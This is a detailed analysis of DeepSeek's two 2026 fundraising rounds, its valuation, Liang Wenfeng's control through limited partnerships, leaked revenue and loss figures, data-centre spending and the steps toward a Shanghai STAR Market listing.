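China's public company register lists DeepSeek's shareholders and their stakes, but the filing does not disclose how much the investors paid, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) notes. The prices, voting terms and lock-ups come from press reports, mostly based on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. The reported sums are mostly consistent with the registered stakes.

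### The first round, June 2026

DeepSeek's first outside fundraising brought in about 51 billion yuan, and its largest contributor was the founder. Liang put in around 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Earlier speculation had been that a state fund for the chip industry would lead the round. 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) lists the other contributions:

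- Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat: about 10 billion yuan
- CATL, a maker of electric-car batteries, with its affiliate Puquan Capital: about 5 billion
- NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital: about 3 billion each
- Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang, also investment firms: about 1.5 billion each
- the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund: about 0.98 billion

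With Liang's money, that makes 50.98 billion yuan.

All the outside investors except the national fund own their DeepSeek shares through Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership formed in May 2026. 科创板日报 (STAR Market Daily) reported in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) that when the partnership appeared in the register in July, Tencent had just over a third of it, CATL and Puquan nearly 17% between them, and NetEase about 10%. These are the proportions one would expect if the partnership received 30 billion yuan and the press reported each investor's amount correctly.

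### What was DeepSeek worth in June?

Yicai put DeepSeek's post-money valuation at about 330 billion yuan, 字母榜 at more than 350 billion, 金融界 at nearly 400 billion and Jiang's source at about 400 billion. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) estimated 320 to 350 billion, using two of the disclosures that some listed Chinese companies had to make after buying small indirect stakes.

The register allows a closer estimate of DeepSeek's valuation, because registered capital works well as a count of shares. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million yuan to about 16.45 million on 14 July. After that, Chengli held 8.52% of the company and the national fund 0.28%, or 8.80% together. They reportedly paid 30.98 billion yuan for these stakes, which implies a valuation of about 352 billion yuan after the round. Subtracting the 51 billion raised gives a pre-money valuation of about 301 billion.

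The other figures may come from simple mistakes. Adding only the outsiders' 31 billion yuan to 300 billion gives 331 billion. Mistaking 350 billion for the pre-money valuation and adding the round again gives about 400 billion. Rounding in dollars also makes the figures less precise. 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026) put the valuation at US$50 billion, which is about 338 billion yuan at the exchange rate Jiang used.

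Liang's 20 billion yuan is harder to trace, because Chengli and the national fund took the whole July increase in registered capital. However, DeepSeek's registered capital was 10 million yuan in 2023, and the company added another 5 million before the outsiders invested. Liang now holds about 5.1 million in his own name, so he probably took all or nearly all of that earlier increase.

At the outsiders' price, 5 million yuan of registered capital would have cost about 107 billion yuan. Liang may have bought it on easier terms, or he may have put in the 20 billion yuan without receiving new shares for it. A listing prospectus must show how a company's share capital has changed, so Yan will probably have to explain this transaction to the exchange.

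Jiang wrote that leading the round would ensure Liang still steered the company, but Liang would have kept a large majority even if outsiders had supplied all 51 billion yuan at the same price. They would then have owned about 14.5% of DeepSeek instead of 8.8%.

### The second round, July to November 2026

DeepSeek went back to investors in mid-July, about a month after the first round closed. It planned to raise 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion and to sign in late August, according to dealmakers quoted in the magazine 财经 (Caijing) and cited by 金融界. That valuation was about 42% higher than June's 352 billion.

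Investor demand pushed the funding target up twice, to about 100 billion yuan, and the round ended at about 105.5 billion, according to Yicai. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises a different explanation from The Information, an American technology news site, which reported that chip prices were climbing and DeepSeek wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended. Both explanations could be true, since strong demand would have let DeepSeek raise the extra money it wanted.

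The register recorded the change on 17 November, according to a 21财经 item that 钛媒体 carried as *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* (2026). DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3.4712 million yuan to 19.9187 million. A second holding vehicle, Hangzhou Chengyan, received most of the new shares, about 3.4390 million yuan of capital or 17.265% of the company, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026).

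That leaves about 32,200 yuan of registered capital, which the national fund almost certainly took. The fund's stake rose from 0.28% to 0.3925% in a round that diluted everyone who did not buy, an increase of about 32,100 yuan in registered capital. At the round's price, those shares cost about 0.98 billion yuan, the same sum the fund had paid in June. The Information reported that the fund had put in about 1 billion yuan again.

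The usual figure for the post-money valuation, 615.5 billion yuan, is probably 10 billion too high. Adding 105.5 billion to a pre-money valuation of 500 billion gives 605.5 billion, and the register supports the lower total:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| New shares as a part of all DeepSeek shares (3.4712 ÷ 19.9187) | 17.43% |
| 105.5 ÷ 605.5 | 17.42% |
| 105.5 ÷ 615.5 | 17.14% |

Chengyan's own 17.265% is slightly below the first figure because it excludes the national fund's purchase. One outlet may have mistyped a digit that the others then copied.

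Several outlets, including 红星资本局 in *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026), put the round at 100 to 105.5 billion yuan. The partners' stakes suggest the top of that range, because investors generally commit round sums. Without the national fund's part, a round of 105.5 billion would have brought Chengyan about 104.5 billion. Tencent's 9.5653% of Chengyan would then have cost 10 billion yuan, China Mobile's 7.6522% 8 billion, and China Telecom's 2.8696% 3 billion. With a round of 100 billion, Tencent's stake would have cost about 9.5 billion and China Mobile's about 7.6 billion.

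Chengyan's registered contributions are much smaller, at 3.439 billion yuan in total and about 329 million for Tencent, and are not the prices the investors paid. The total is a thousand times the registered capital that Chengyan holds in DeepSeek, so whoever set up the partnership probably chose that figure to make the stake easy to divide.

### Who the 31 investors are

*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (科创板日报, 2026) lists the new partners and their stakes. Some groups invested through more than one entity, including CATL, which used three funds, so the 31 partners represent fewer than 30 separate investors. The amounts below assume that Chengyan received 104.5 billion yuan.

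| Type | Partners | Share of Chengyan | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet companies | Tencent, Meituan's Dragonball, NetEase, Ctrip, Xiaohongshu | 17.2% | 18 |
| Manufacturers | CATL, vivo (phones), Midea (appliances), Luxshare (electronics), Geely (cars) | 19.0% | 20 |
| Telecom operators | China Mobile, China Telecom | 10.5% | 11 |
| Chip industry | GigaDevice, the related investment firm Shixi, and an investment firm linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 6.4% | 7 |
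| Securities firms and insurance | CITIC Securities, two entities tied to the investment bank CICC, a fund tied to China Life | 14.3% | 15 |
| Investment firms | Monolith, IDG, Boyu, CPE Yuanfeng, Loyal Valley, Shixiang, Gaorong, Legend, Hengdian, Hongzhuo | 32.5% | 34 |

Tencent, CATL, NetEase and JD.com supplied about two thirds of the outside money in June, so the amounts don't support 红星资本局's contrast between this round and a first one led by financial investors. In the second round, the first four rows of the table come to about 53%. The rounds differed in the variety of industries. Apart from the national fund, which owns its shares directly, JD.com is the only outside investor from June not named among the new partners.

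Some investors hold their stakes in Chengyan indirectly, because DeepSeek made certain industrial companies join funds run by investment firms, and those funds then joined Chengyan. Monolith's fund, for example, put in 7.5 billion yuan and is backed by 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili and Mixue. At least nine securities firms have a share of the round, mostly through such funds, according to 上海证券报's *出资超95亿元！至少9家券商参投DeepSeek* (2026). CITIC Securities, which is also helping DeepSeek prepare its listing, contributed 84% of these firms' combined investment.

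The same layering may explain why two reported investors are not on the list. The Information named the memory-chip maker CXMT, and 腾讯科技 mentioned a state investment platform from the city of Hefei. Either could have invested through one of the funds or dropped out.

State investors supplied about 27% of the money in the second round, compared with 2% in the first, according to The Information. The second-round figure is consistent with the register, where the two telecom operators, the securities and insurance entities, the SMIC-linked firm and the national fund together account for about 28.6 billion of 105.5 billion yuan. Their investment amounts to less than 5% of DeepSeek, and all of it except the national fund's part is held in a vehicle that Liang controls.

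Most of the industrial companies that invested hoped to work with DeepSeek on products, and several of the internet platforms reportedly will. Many investors also wanted to support Chinese AI. Those interested mainly in profit looked more closely at the price, and some decided to wait after calculating how much taxes and fees would reduce their returns.

DeepSeek could be selective about its investors. First-round investors had priority, and the company vetted the contributors to each fund. It rejected one contributor that several investment firms had been competing to bring in. Others asked for better terms through their fund managers and were told there was no room to negotiate. Investors also received relatively little information about the company.

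### What was left for Yan to settle?

DeepSeek had fixed the price and structure of the round before Yan arrived. The pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan dated from July, and the register suggests it never changed. The company formed Chengyan in August. By 9 September, 腾讯科技 had named many of the eventual investors, both existing and new, and on 14 September 投资界 reported hearing that the round was nearly finished.

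The size of the round may have been less settled. On 24 September, three days after Yan reportedly started, The Information described a plan to raise 50 billion yuan by the end of October, according to 智东西. 金融界 reported the same day that DeepSeek was still selecting investors. The Information's next account, on 30 October, put the total at 105.5 billion yuan. Unless the September figure was already out of date, the round more than doubled during Yan's first six weeks.

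Because the price per share stayed the same, DeepSeek had to issue more shares to raise more money. A round of 50 billion yuan would have given the new investors about 9% of the company, and 105.5 billion gave them about 17%. DeepSeek could instead have used the excess demand to ask for a higher price. Yan's duties reportedly included closing the round, so he may have advised on this choice, but no outlet has described what he did.

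### How Liang keeps control

A Chinese limited partnership has two kinds of member. The general partner runs it and acts in its name, including when it votes as a shareholder. Limited partners put in money and share the profits without running anything. DeepSeek's arrangement uses this division in four steps:

1. An investor such as Tencent joins Hangzhou Chengyan as a limited partner.
2. Chengyan, and not Tencent, becomes the shareholder in DeepSeek.
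3. Chengyan's general partner, a company called Hangzhou Chengce, decides how Chengyan votes.
4. Liang owns 99% of Chengce.

Chengce needs almost no money in the vehicle to do this, because a general partner's authority does not depend on how much it has invested. Before the investors came in, Chengyan had registered contributions of only 6,000 yuan, of which Chengce had 83.33%, or 5,000 yuan. Its share has since fallen to 0.0001%, roughly what 5,000 yuan would be out of 3.439 billion. Liang also gave up the small share he held in his own name, but neither change affects his control.

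Chengce is also the general partner of Chengli, the first-round vehicle. Investors who came in through the vehicles in either round have no votes, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (Guo 郭文青, 2026). The partnership agreements are not public, so it is unclear whether the limited partners could replace Chengce, for instance if it broke the agreement.

Unlike the other investors, the national fund owns its DeepSeek shares directly. A direct shareholder in a Chinese limited company normally votes in proportion to its stake. The fund paid about the same price per share as the others, so it paid nothing extra for its vote. But its stake is only 0.3925%, so the vote has little practical weight.

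界面新闻 (Jiemian News), in *千亿融资落定！DeepSeek完成工商变更* (2026), lists all five shareholders after the second round:

| Shareholder | Stake in DeepSeek | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.7020% | Mostly Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.6041% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 17.2650% | Second-round investors |
| Hangzhou Chengli | 7.0364% | First-round investors |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.3925% | The fund |

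证券时报 calculated that Liang owns 67.42% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly. If so, he owns about 84% of Ningbo Cheng'en, and its other partners own the rest, which is equal to nearly 8% of DeepSeek. The same holdings gave Liang roughly 82% of DeepSeek after the first round, and the second round diluted his stake by about 14 percentage points.

Liang's share of the votes is larger than his ownership stake. He almost certainly controls Ningbo Cheng'en, given how much of it he owns. Its votes, his own and those of the two vehicles together give him about 99.6% of the votes, and the national fund has the rest.

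Liang would have a majority even without the vehicles, because Ningbo Cheng'en's shares and his own total 75.3%. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes for a company's largest decisions, such as changing its charter, so the outside investors could not have blocked Liang even with full voting rights.

The structure also leaves DeepSeek with three outside parties to deal with, instead of dozens of shareholders who could each ask to see the books or demand a board seat. It protects Liang against future dilution too. If DeepSeek listed and issued new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, the combined stake of Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en would fall to about 67.8%, barely over two thirds. With the vehicles' votes, he would have nearly 90%, provided the partnerships still existed and had not sold.

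Each investor's stake in DeepSeek is much smaller than its stake in the vehicle it invested through. Tencent is the largest outside investor but has no vote. It owns 9.5653% of Chengyan, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, giving Tencent about 1.65% of the company. Its one-third stake in Chengli adds about 2.35%. In total, Tencent has paid 20 billion yuan over two rounds for about 4% of DeepSeek, worth about 24 billion yuan at the second round's price.

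### When can the investors sell?

First-round investors in Chengli agreed not to sell for five years, a lock-up that ends early if DeepSeek goes public, according to The Information's account in 智东西. In early September, 腾讯科技 expected the second round's lock-up to be three years, to suit the requirements for a STAR Market listing. The round was still open then, so the final terms may be different.

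Neither report says when the lock-ups began. If they began at the two registrations, the first would end in July 2031 and the second in November 2029. The later investors paid a higher price but might be free to sell 20 months earlier.

DeepSeek is reportedly aiming to list in 2027. A listing then would make the five-year term irrelevant, and the holding periods set by Chinese regulators would apply instead. Those periods can last three years for investors who buy in the year before the application, which may explain the three-year figure for the second round.

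The end of a lock-up can hurt a company's share price. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu fell sharply after the companies listed, partly because early investors sold once they were allowed to, according to The Information. Chengli and Chengyan together hold 24.3% of DeepSeek, worth about 147 billion yuan at the second round's price, so Yan would need to prepare the market well before those shares could be sold. The investors would also depend on Liang's company, Chengce, which decides when the vehicles sell their shares unless the partnership agreements provide otherwise.

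## What do DeepSeek's accounts show, and what must the new money pay for?

DeepSeek raised about 156.5 billion yuan in 2026, more than 300 times its January to July revenue of about 475 million yuan. The revenue figure comes from The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, published in late August, which cited two people with knowledge of the company's financial data. DeepSeek has published no accounts and did not respond to requests for comment.

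More of the report's figures appear in other outlets' articles, including 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) and The Standard's *DeepSeeks first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*. These articles all rely on the same report, so their agreement doesn't confirm its figures.

| | January to July 2026 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 475 million yuan | About 48 million yuan (calculated) |
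| Net loss | 715 million yuan | 935 million yuan |
| Gross margin, whole company | 44.6% | Not reported |
| Gross margin, API | 82.9% | Not reported |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | About 11 billion yuan | About 1.2 billion yuan |

### Ten times what?

The "tenfold" growth in many headlines compares seven months of 2026 with all twelve months of 2025, so the 2025 revenue in the table can be calculated as a tenth of 475 million yuan. In *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, 张 calls the growth year-on-year, which would mean a comparison with January to July 2025. Nobody has reported revenue for those months, but it cannot have been more than the full year's 48 million yuan, so year-on-year growth was probably well above tenfold. Average monthly revenue rose about 17-fold, from 4 million yuan to 68 million.

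The average monthly loss grew by about 30%, from 78 million yuan to 102 million. The same mismatch obscures this in 张's account, which describes the loss as narrowing from 935 million yuan to 715 million.

### Why are there two gross margins?

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct costs of what a company sold. For a model developer, the main direct cost is running the computers that answer requests. Research and the training of new models are not direct costs, so a company can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

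DeepSeek spent about 17 yuan on serving API customers for every 100 yuan they paid. Across the whole company, it spent about 55 yuan for every 100 yuan of revenue. Nearly all its revenue comes from the API, according to 199IT's *The Information：DeepSeek年化收入10亿美元，增长一倍以上* (2026), so something other than the API must have large costs and almost no income.

Direct costs for the seven months were about 263 million yuan, of which the API accounts for at most 81 million. The other 182 million probably came from the free chatbot, which carries no advertising and earns nothing. If all of it did, the chatbot cost about 26 million yuan a month, or about 0.2 yuan for each of its 129 million monthly users, which makes it an inexpensive way to promote the API.

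DeepSeek's company-wide margin of 44.6% is a little higher than OpenAI's, which was 39% in the first quarter of 2026. It is likely to finish well below Anthropic's, which was 40% in 2025 and is expected to be 63% for 2026. Zhang compares these two companies' margins with DeepSeek's 82.9%, which does not cover the whole company.

A high API margin is still impressive given DeepSeek's low prices. Even after an increase in August, a million tokens (word fragments) of output from its V4-Pro model cost US$3.96 at peak times, compared with $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek manages this by getting more work out of each chip. Its V4.1-Flash model, released in September, needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as its predecessor to keep track of a conversation, according to company figures reported in Huxiu's *DeepSeek 完成史上最大规模融资* (2026).

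### How can a company spend 11 billion yuan and lose 715 million?

A net loss is the amount by which a period's costs exceed its income. The price of a machine is added to those costs gradually, as depreciation, so the net loss is not a measure of infrastructure spending.

Suppose a company pays 60 million yuan for servers that it expects to use for five years, and charges 1 million yuan a month against profit. If the servers go into use on 1 July, the accounts for January to July show a cost of 1 million yuan, although the company has already paid 60 million. Rent instead becomes a cost in the months when the company uses the rented machines, even if it paid in advance.

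The 11 billion yuan covers both rented servers and purchases of chips and other equipment. No outlet has reported the split, but DeepSeek's loss puts a rough limit on the rent. Revenue of 475 million yuan and a loss of 715 million imply total costs of about 1.19 billion. Rent for those seven months must fit within that total, unless DeepSeek had a lot of other income, such as subsidies or investment gains, to offset it. So nearly 10 billion yuan of the spending had probably not been recorded as a cost by the end of July. It must have gone mostly on equipment, deposits for chips or rent paid in advance.

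The costs recorded in the accounts can be roughly split between training, answering requests and everything else. Liang told investors in September that more than 70% of DeepSeek's computing power goes into training new models and less than 30% into answering requests. If the 263 million yuan of direct costs paid for that 30%, training cost at least 610 million. That would leave about 310 million for salaries and everything else, or around 1 million yuan for each of some 300 employees over seven months. These amounts are plausible, which lends slight support to the leaked figures, but the calculation assumes that the September split held all year and that a chip costs the same for training as for answering requests.

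DeepSeek will record the postponed costs as expenses in later years. If it bought 10 billion yuan of equipment and wrote it off over five years, the annual expense would be 2 billion yuan, more than twice its 2025 loss. If it used three years instead, the annual expense would be 3.3 billion yuan. The period that Yan helps choose could therefore change the reported loss by more than 1 billion yuan a year.

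### Is revenue now US$1 billion a year?

The newest revenue figure, $1 billion annualized, is much higher. In late September, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter. Huxiu still used the figure on 22 October, and no newer one had appeared by early December.

This is a run rate, meaning recent revenue multiplied up to a full year. A shop that takes 10,000 yuan in its best week has a run rate of 520,000 yuan based on that week, even if it takes much less in the other 51. Huxiu warns that DeepSeek has not earned US$1 billion in a year. At 6.72 yuan to the dollar, the exchange rate implied by the August report's figures, the run rate is about 6.7 billion yuan a year, or 560 million a month. One month at that pace would bring in more than January to July combined.

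Liang gave the figure himself at a meeting with investors while he was selling them shares. 张 adds in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* that participants had to accept strict confidentiality terms. Liang had a reason to present the business well, and outsiders could not check the calculation.

The booked revenue is hard to reconcile with a run rate reported earlier. In mid-July, The Information put annualised revenue at $400 million to $500 million, or at least $33 million a month. Booked revenue for January to July was $70.7 million. If June and July each brought in $33 million, only about $4 million remains for January to May combined. This is just possible, because DeepSeek averaged about $0.6 million a month in 2025. Otherwise, the July run rate may have been based on a few unusually good days, or included money that customers had paid in advance and not yet used. An auditor would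 count such payments as revenue only when DeepSeek provided the service.

Higher prices are a simpler explanation for the doubling between July and September. On 17 August, DeepSeek raised its prices and started charging twice as much at peak times as at quiet ones. For V4-Flash, its smaller model, the price of output rose to 4.5 times its old level at peak times and 2.25 times at quiet ones. V4-Pro's output prices rose about as much, though some input prices rose less. Revenue growth of 2 to 2.5 times could therefore have come entirely from the price rise. Liang told investors that the increase had not shrunk the customer base and that demand was still strong. Both statements could be true even if each customer was sending fewer requests.

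If the September pace lasts, DeepSeek may be closer to breaking even than its reported loss suggests. Revenue of 6.7 billion yuan at a gross margin of 44.6% would produce a gross profit of about 3 billion. Research and overheads ran at about 1.6 billion a year in January to July, and writing off the new equipment might add 2 billion. The result would be a loss of around 0.6 billion, though higher prices have probably improved the margin since. This estimate excludes everything DeepSeek plans to buy next.

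### What are investors paying for each yuan of sales?

Investors often judge a fast-growing company's valuation by dividing it by annual revenue, since there is no profit to use instead. For DeepSeek, that ratio depends almost entirely on which revenue figure they choose.

| Revenue figure | Billion yuan a year | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January to July average, annualised | 0.81 | Roughly 750 |
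| Run rate reported in July | 2.7 to 3.4 | 180 to 225 |
| Run rate reported in September | 6.7 | About 90 |

The table uses a post-money valuation of 605.5 billion yuan, the total that best fits the company register. Using the 615.5 billion yuan that 红星资本局 and others reported would hardly change the table.

The multiple of 750 is too high, because an average over seven months of rapid growth understates how much revenue the company was making by July. The multiple of 90 may be too low, since it depends on customers paying the new prices for a year. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Revenue Nears $500 Million as Chinese AI Startup Eyes IPO* gives a multiple of about 148, apparently the planned pre-money valuation divided by the top of the July range.

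Even 90 times revenue is high for the industry. In October, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation that might exceed $1.4 trillion, and some investors were discussing a valuation of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic's IPO, according to Reuters reports summarised by Huxiu. Those valuations are about 35 times revenue for OpenAI and 23 times for Anthropic, based on the run rates reported in August. The multiples in October were probably lower, because revenue had grown since then.

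DeepSeek's closest listed rivals are Zhipu and MiniMax. The table below uses figures from 张 and 智东西.

| Company | Run rate, US$ billion | Date of figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | September 2026 | Liang, through unnamed sources |
| Zhipu | 1.8 | Reported September 2026 | Company announcement |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | August 2026 | Company announcement |
| OpenAI | 40 | August 2026 | Press report |
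| Anthropic | More than 65 | August 2026 | Press report |

So Zhipu was selling at almost twice DeepSeek's pace, and MiniMax was not far behind. MiniMax's run rate had been only $0.15 billion in February. It released the new figure overnight after DeepSeek's results leaked, according to 钛媒体's *烧钱与营收并进，DeepSeek被曝前七个月收入4.75亿元，Minimax连夜披露ARR暴涨500%*. The headline's 500% overstates the rise from $0.15 billion to $0.8 billion, which is about 430%. Companies choose how to calculate a run rate and when to announce it, so small differences in this table mean little.

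Zhipu and MiniMax do more than DeepSeek to make money from their models. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and Liang told investors that raising revenue was still not a priority. An investor who pays 90 times revenue is therefore paying mostly for what DeepSeek's researchers might build next, or for the chance that Liang changes his mind about charging.

One market insider told 腾讯科技 that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing, about 220 to 370 times the September run rate. The insider gave no calculation, and a high forecast benefits existing shareholders.

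### How long would the money last?

From January to July, DeepSeek spent about 1.57 billion yuan a month on infrastructure. At that pace, the 156.5 billion it raised in 2026 would last a little over eight years. Chips age so quickly that a company would have little reason to raise eight years of funding at once, so DeepSeek is probably planning to spend much faster.

By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek was probably spending faster than the average suggests, because the first round closed only in June and much of the 11 billion yuan may have been spent after that. DeepSeek had also spent some of the first round's money before the second round began. If it spent 19 billion yuan in the first year, about the January to July pace, and doubled its spending every year afterwards, the full 156.5 billion would run out early in the fourth year.

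Competition is one reason for the hurry. In June, The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted its first fundraising. According to 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026), the second round is meant to fund computing infrastructure, model development, and hiring and keeping staff.

智通财经 reports that funds belonging to DeepSeek bought about 175 million yuan of shares in the listing of the memory-chip maker CXMT and 141 million yuan in that of the robot maker Unitree. These sums are tiny beside the two funding rounds, but together they equal two thirds of DeepSeek's revenue for January to July, and changes in the shares' value could noticeably affect its reported loss.

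### The data centre at Ulanqab

The largest known project is a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, about 350 kilometres north-west of Beijing. DeepSeek wants one gigawatt of computing capacity there, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026). Data centres are measured by the electricity they can use, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In July 2026, no Chinese company was running a site nearly that large, though Zhipu was also building one and American companies had projects of three and five gigawatts. Ulanqab's average temperature of about 4°C makes cooling the machines cheaper.

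DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. But the company said in a job advertisement that new employees would help to build a gigawatt-scale data-centre campus, without saying where. The advertisement is better evidence than an unnamed source for the project's size, but not for its location or timetable.

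In September, Bloomberg's sources added that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips from Huawei (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. A cluster of 160,000 chips would use only part of the site's one-gigawatt capacity, which works out to about 6 kilowatts per chip, several times what an AI chip and its cooling normally need.

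DeepSeek intends to use the Huawei chips to answer users' requests and has no current plan to train models on them. The order would therefore do little for training, which takes up most of its computing power. DeepSeek will have to pay for training chips as well, or free the ones it has by moving enough everyday work to Ulanqab. At the September meeting, Liang described freeing them by running smaller models on graphics chips made for video games. In DeepSeek's own tests, these models ran smoothly on such chips and could handle most everyday tasks.

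The cost of the site is uncertain. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* called it unclear in the summer, and Top华人科创社 later put the expected total at tens of billions of yuan, which it attributed to a September Bloomberg report. If each Huawei chip cost 100,000 yuan, a round number for illustration only, the first 160,000 chips would cost 16 billion yuan. That is more than DeepSeek spent on all its infrastructure from January to July, and it excludes buildings, power equipment and networking.

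DeepSeek plans to build part of the capacity itself and lease the rest from other companies. Building requires a lot of cash upfront, though the cost is recorded as an expense over several years. Leasing spreads the payments out but commits the company to rent even if demand is weak. The mix matters for a finance chief because at least part of the site isn't due to start running until late 2027 or early 2028, so DeepSeek would be paying for much of it well before it earned anything there.

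DeepSeek is also exploring chips of its own, according to Top华人科创社, and Hess mentions investment in chipmaking. Neither source gives a budget or a date. Advanced chip design projects are expensive and often fail, so this could become a large cost, but there is too little information to include it in an estimate.

### Can shares keep the researchers?

DeepSeek had about 300 employees in September 2026, when it advertised 150 jobs in a single team, Harness. The team builds the software that lets a model act as an agent, for example by running programs and checking the results. Top华人科创社 reported a rumour that DeepSeek wanted 1,000 employees by the end of the year. That would have meant more than tripling its staff in under four months, so it was probably not a firm target.

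Salaries are a small part of DeepSeek's costs. At the rough cost per employee worked out above, 1,000 people would cost about 1.8 billion yuan a year, a little over 1% of the money raised. It is harder to keep the few dozen researchers whom competitors want. ByteDance and Xiaomi have recently been offering them high pay, according to Bianews's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Reuters' sources said Liang wanted to use the STAR Market listing to offer core researchers more attractive share incentives.

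A share option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Suppose that in June a researcher received options on 10 million yuan of DeepSeek shares at the first round's price. The second round's price was about 42% higher, so the options would have gained about 4.2 million yuan. But a private company's shares have no open market, so the researcher could not spend the gain until DeepSeek or an investor offered to buy the shares. Xiaomi is listed in Hong Kong, so anyone offered its shares can look up their current price.

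A listing would also give DeepSeek's shares a public price, and staff could sell them once any lock-up ended. The company could offer large rewards in shares instead of cash salaries, leaving more money for chips. Employees usually receive such shares over several years and lose the rest if they leave early, so shares are better than a bonus at keeping people.

Options work less well when the company's valuation is already high. Early employees could gain a great deal, but someone who receives options at a valuation of 600 billion yuan profits only if DeepSeek's value rises further. If the shares fall after the listing, as those of Zhipu and MiniMax did, recent options may be worth nothing, and competitors will know it. Researchers who become rich may leave anyway, to start companies or to stop working.

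A company that grants share options must also estimate their value and deduct it from profit over the years in which employees earn them, although it pays out no cash. At the second round's price, a grant of 1% of DeepSeek would be worth about 6 billion yuan. Spread over four years, it would add about 1.5 billion yuan a year to the reported loss, more than DeepSeek lost in 2025.

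## What must DeepSeek and its finance chief do before a Shanghai listing?

A company needs two approvals to list on the STAR Market. The Shanghai Stock Exchange reviews the application first. If the company meets the conditions, the exchange passes its opinion to the national regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which decides whether to register the share sale. The exchange's review rules set out this order in 2020, and it still applied in June 2026, when 可 (2026), in *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”；美图推出8款AI新品*, noted that Zhipu still needed both approvals.

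The company does most of the work earlier, with the securities firm that prepares it for listing. According to 金融界, DeepSeek was only starting that work on 9 September, when CITIC Securities was examining the company and the two had not yet signed a tutoring agreement.

| Step | What happens | The finance chief's part |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | The securities firm examines the business, its owners and its books | Supply the records and explain them |
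| Conversion | The company becomes a joint-stock company | Produce the audited balance sheet that the conversion needs |
| Tutoring | The securities firm trains the managers and fixes weaknesses | Build financial controls and sit a test |
| Application | The sponsor files the prospectus and audited accounts | Sign both |
| Exchange's questions | The exchange sends written questions and publishes the answers | Draft the financial answers with the auditors |
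| Committee review | The exchange's listing committee questions the company and votes | Prepare the figures and help answer |
| Registration | The CSRC accepts or refuses the share sale | Keep the accounts up to date |
| Pricing | Professional investors bid for shares | Meet them and explain the business |

### Before the application

DeepSeek is a limited liability company, whose owners hold percentages of its registered capital. To sell shares to the public, it must become a joint-stock company, whose capital is divided into shares. The CSRC's 2023 registration rules require an applicant to have been in business for at least three years. A company that converts at the book value of its net assets can count the years before the conversion. DeepSeek's legal entity was established in July 2023, so it passed the three-year mark in July 2026, the month Bloomberg first reported its listing plans.

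The conversion also has to increase DeepSeek's share capital. The company's registered capital is 19.9187 million yuan, and the exchange requires at least 30 million yuan of share capital after an offering. DeepSeek can do this without new money by turning part of what investors paid above the registered amount into shares.

The minimum size of the offering depends on how many shares DeepSeek has. A STAR Market company normally has to sell at least 25% of its shares to the public, or 10% if its share capital exceeds 400 million yuan. At the second round's valuation of about 605.5 billion yuan, selling 25% would raise about 202 billion yuan and selling 10% about 67 billion. DeepSeek will almost certainly create enough shares to qualify for the 10% minimum, which would still raise more than its first round did.

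Tutoring starts when DeepSeek and a securities firm sign an agreement and register it with the CSRC's local office in Zhejiang province. It normally lasts at least three months. Directors, large shareholders and senior managers, including Yan, study securities law, accounting rules and their own duties, and then take a test. The local office can take another 20 working days to check the results.

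### The review and the sale

Under the 2023 rules, the exchange and the CSRC have a combined three months after the application to reach a decision. The company and its advisers have up to three more months to answer questions, and some interruptions do not count towards either limit. Since 2025, the exchange has let some technology companies submit their documents for a confidential preview, so DeepSeek could be further along than the public record shows.

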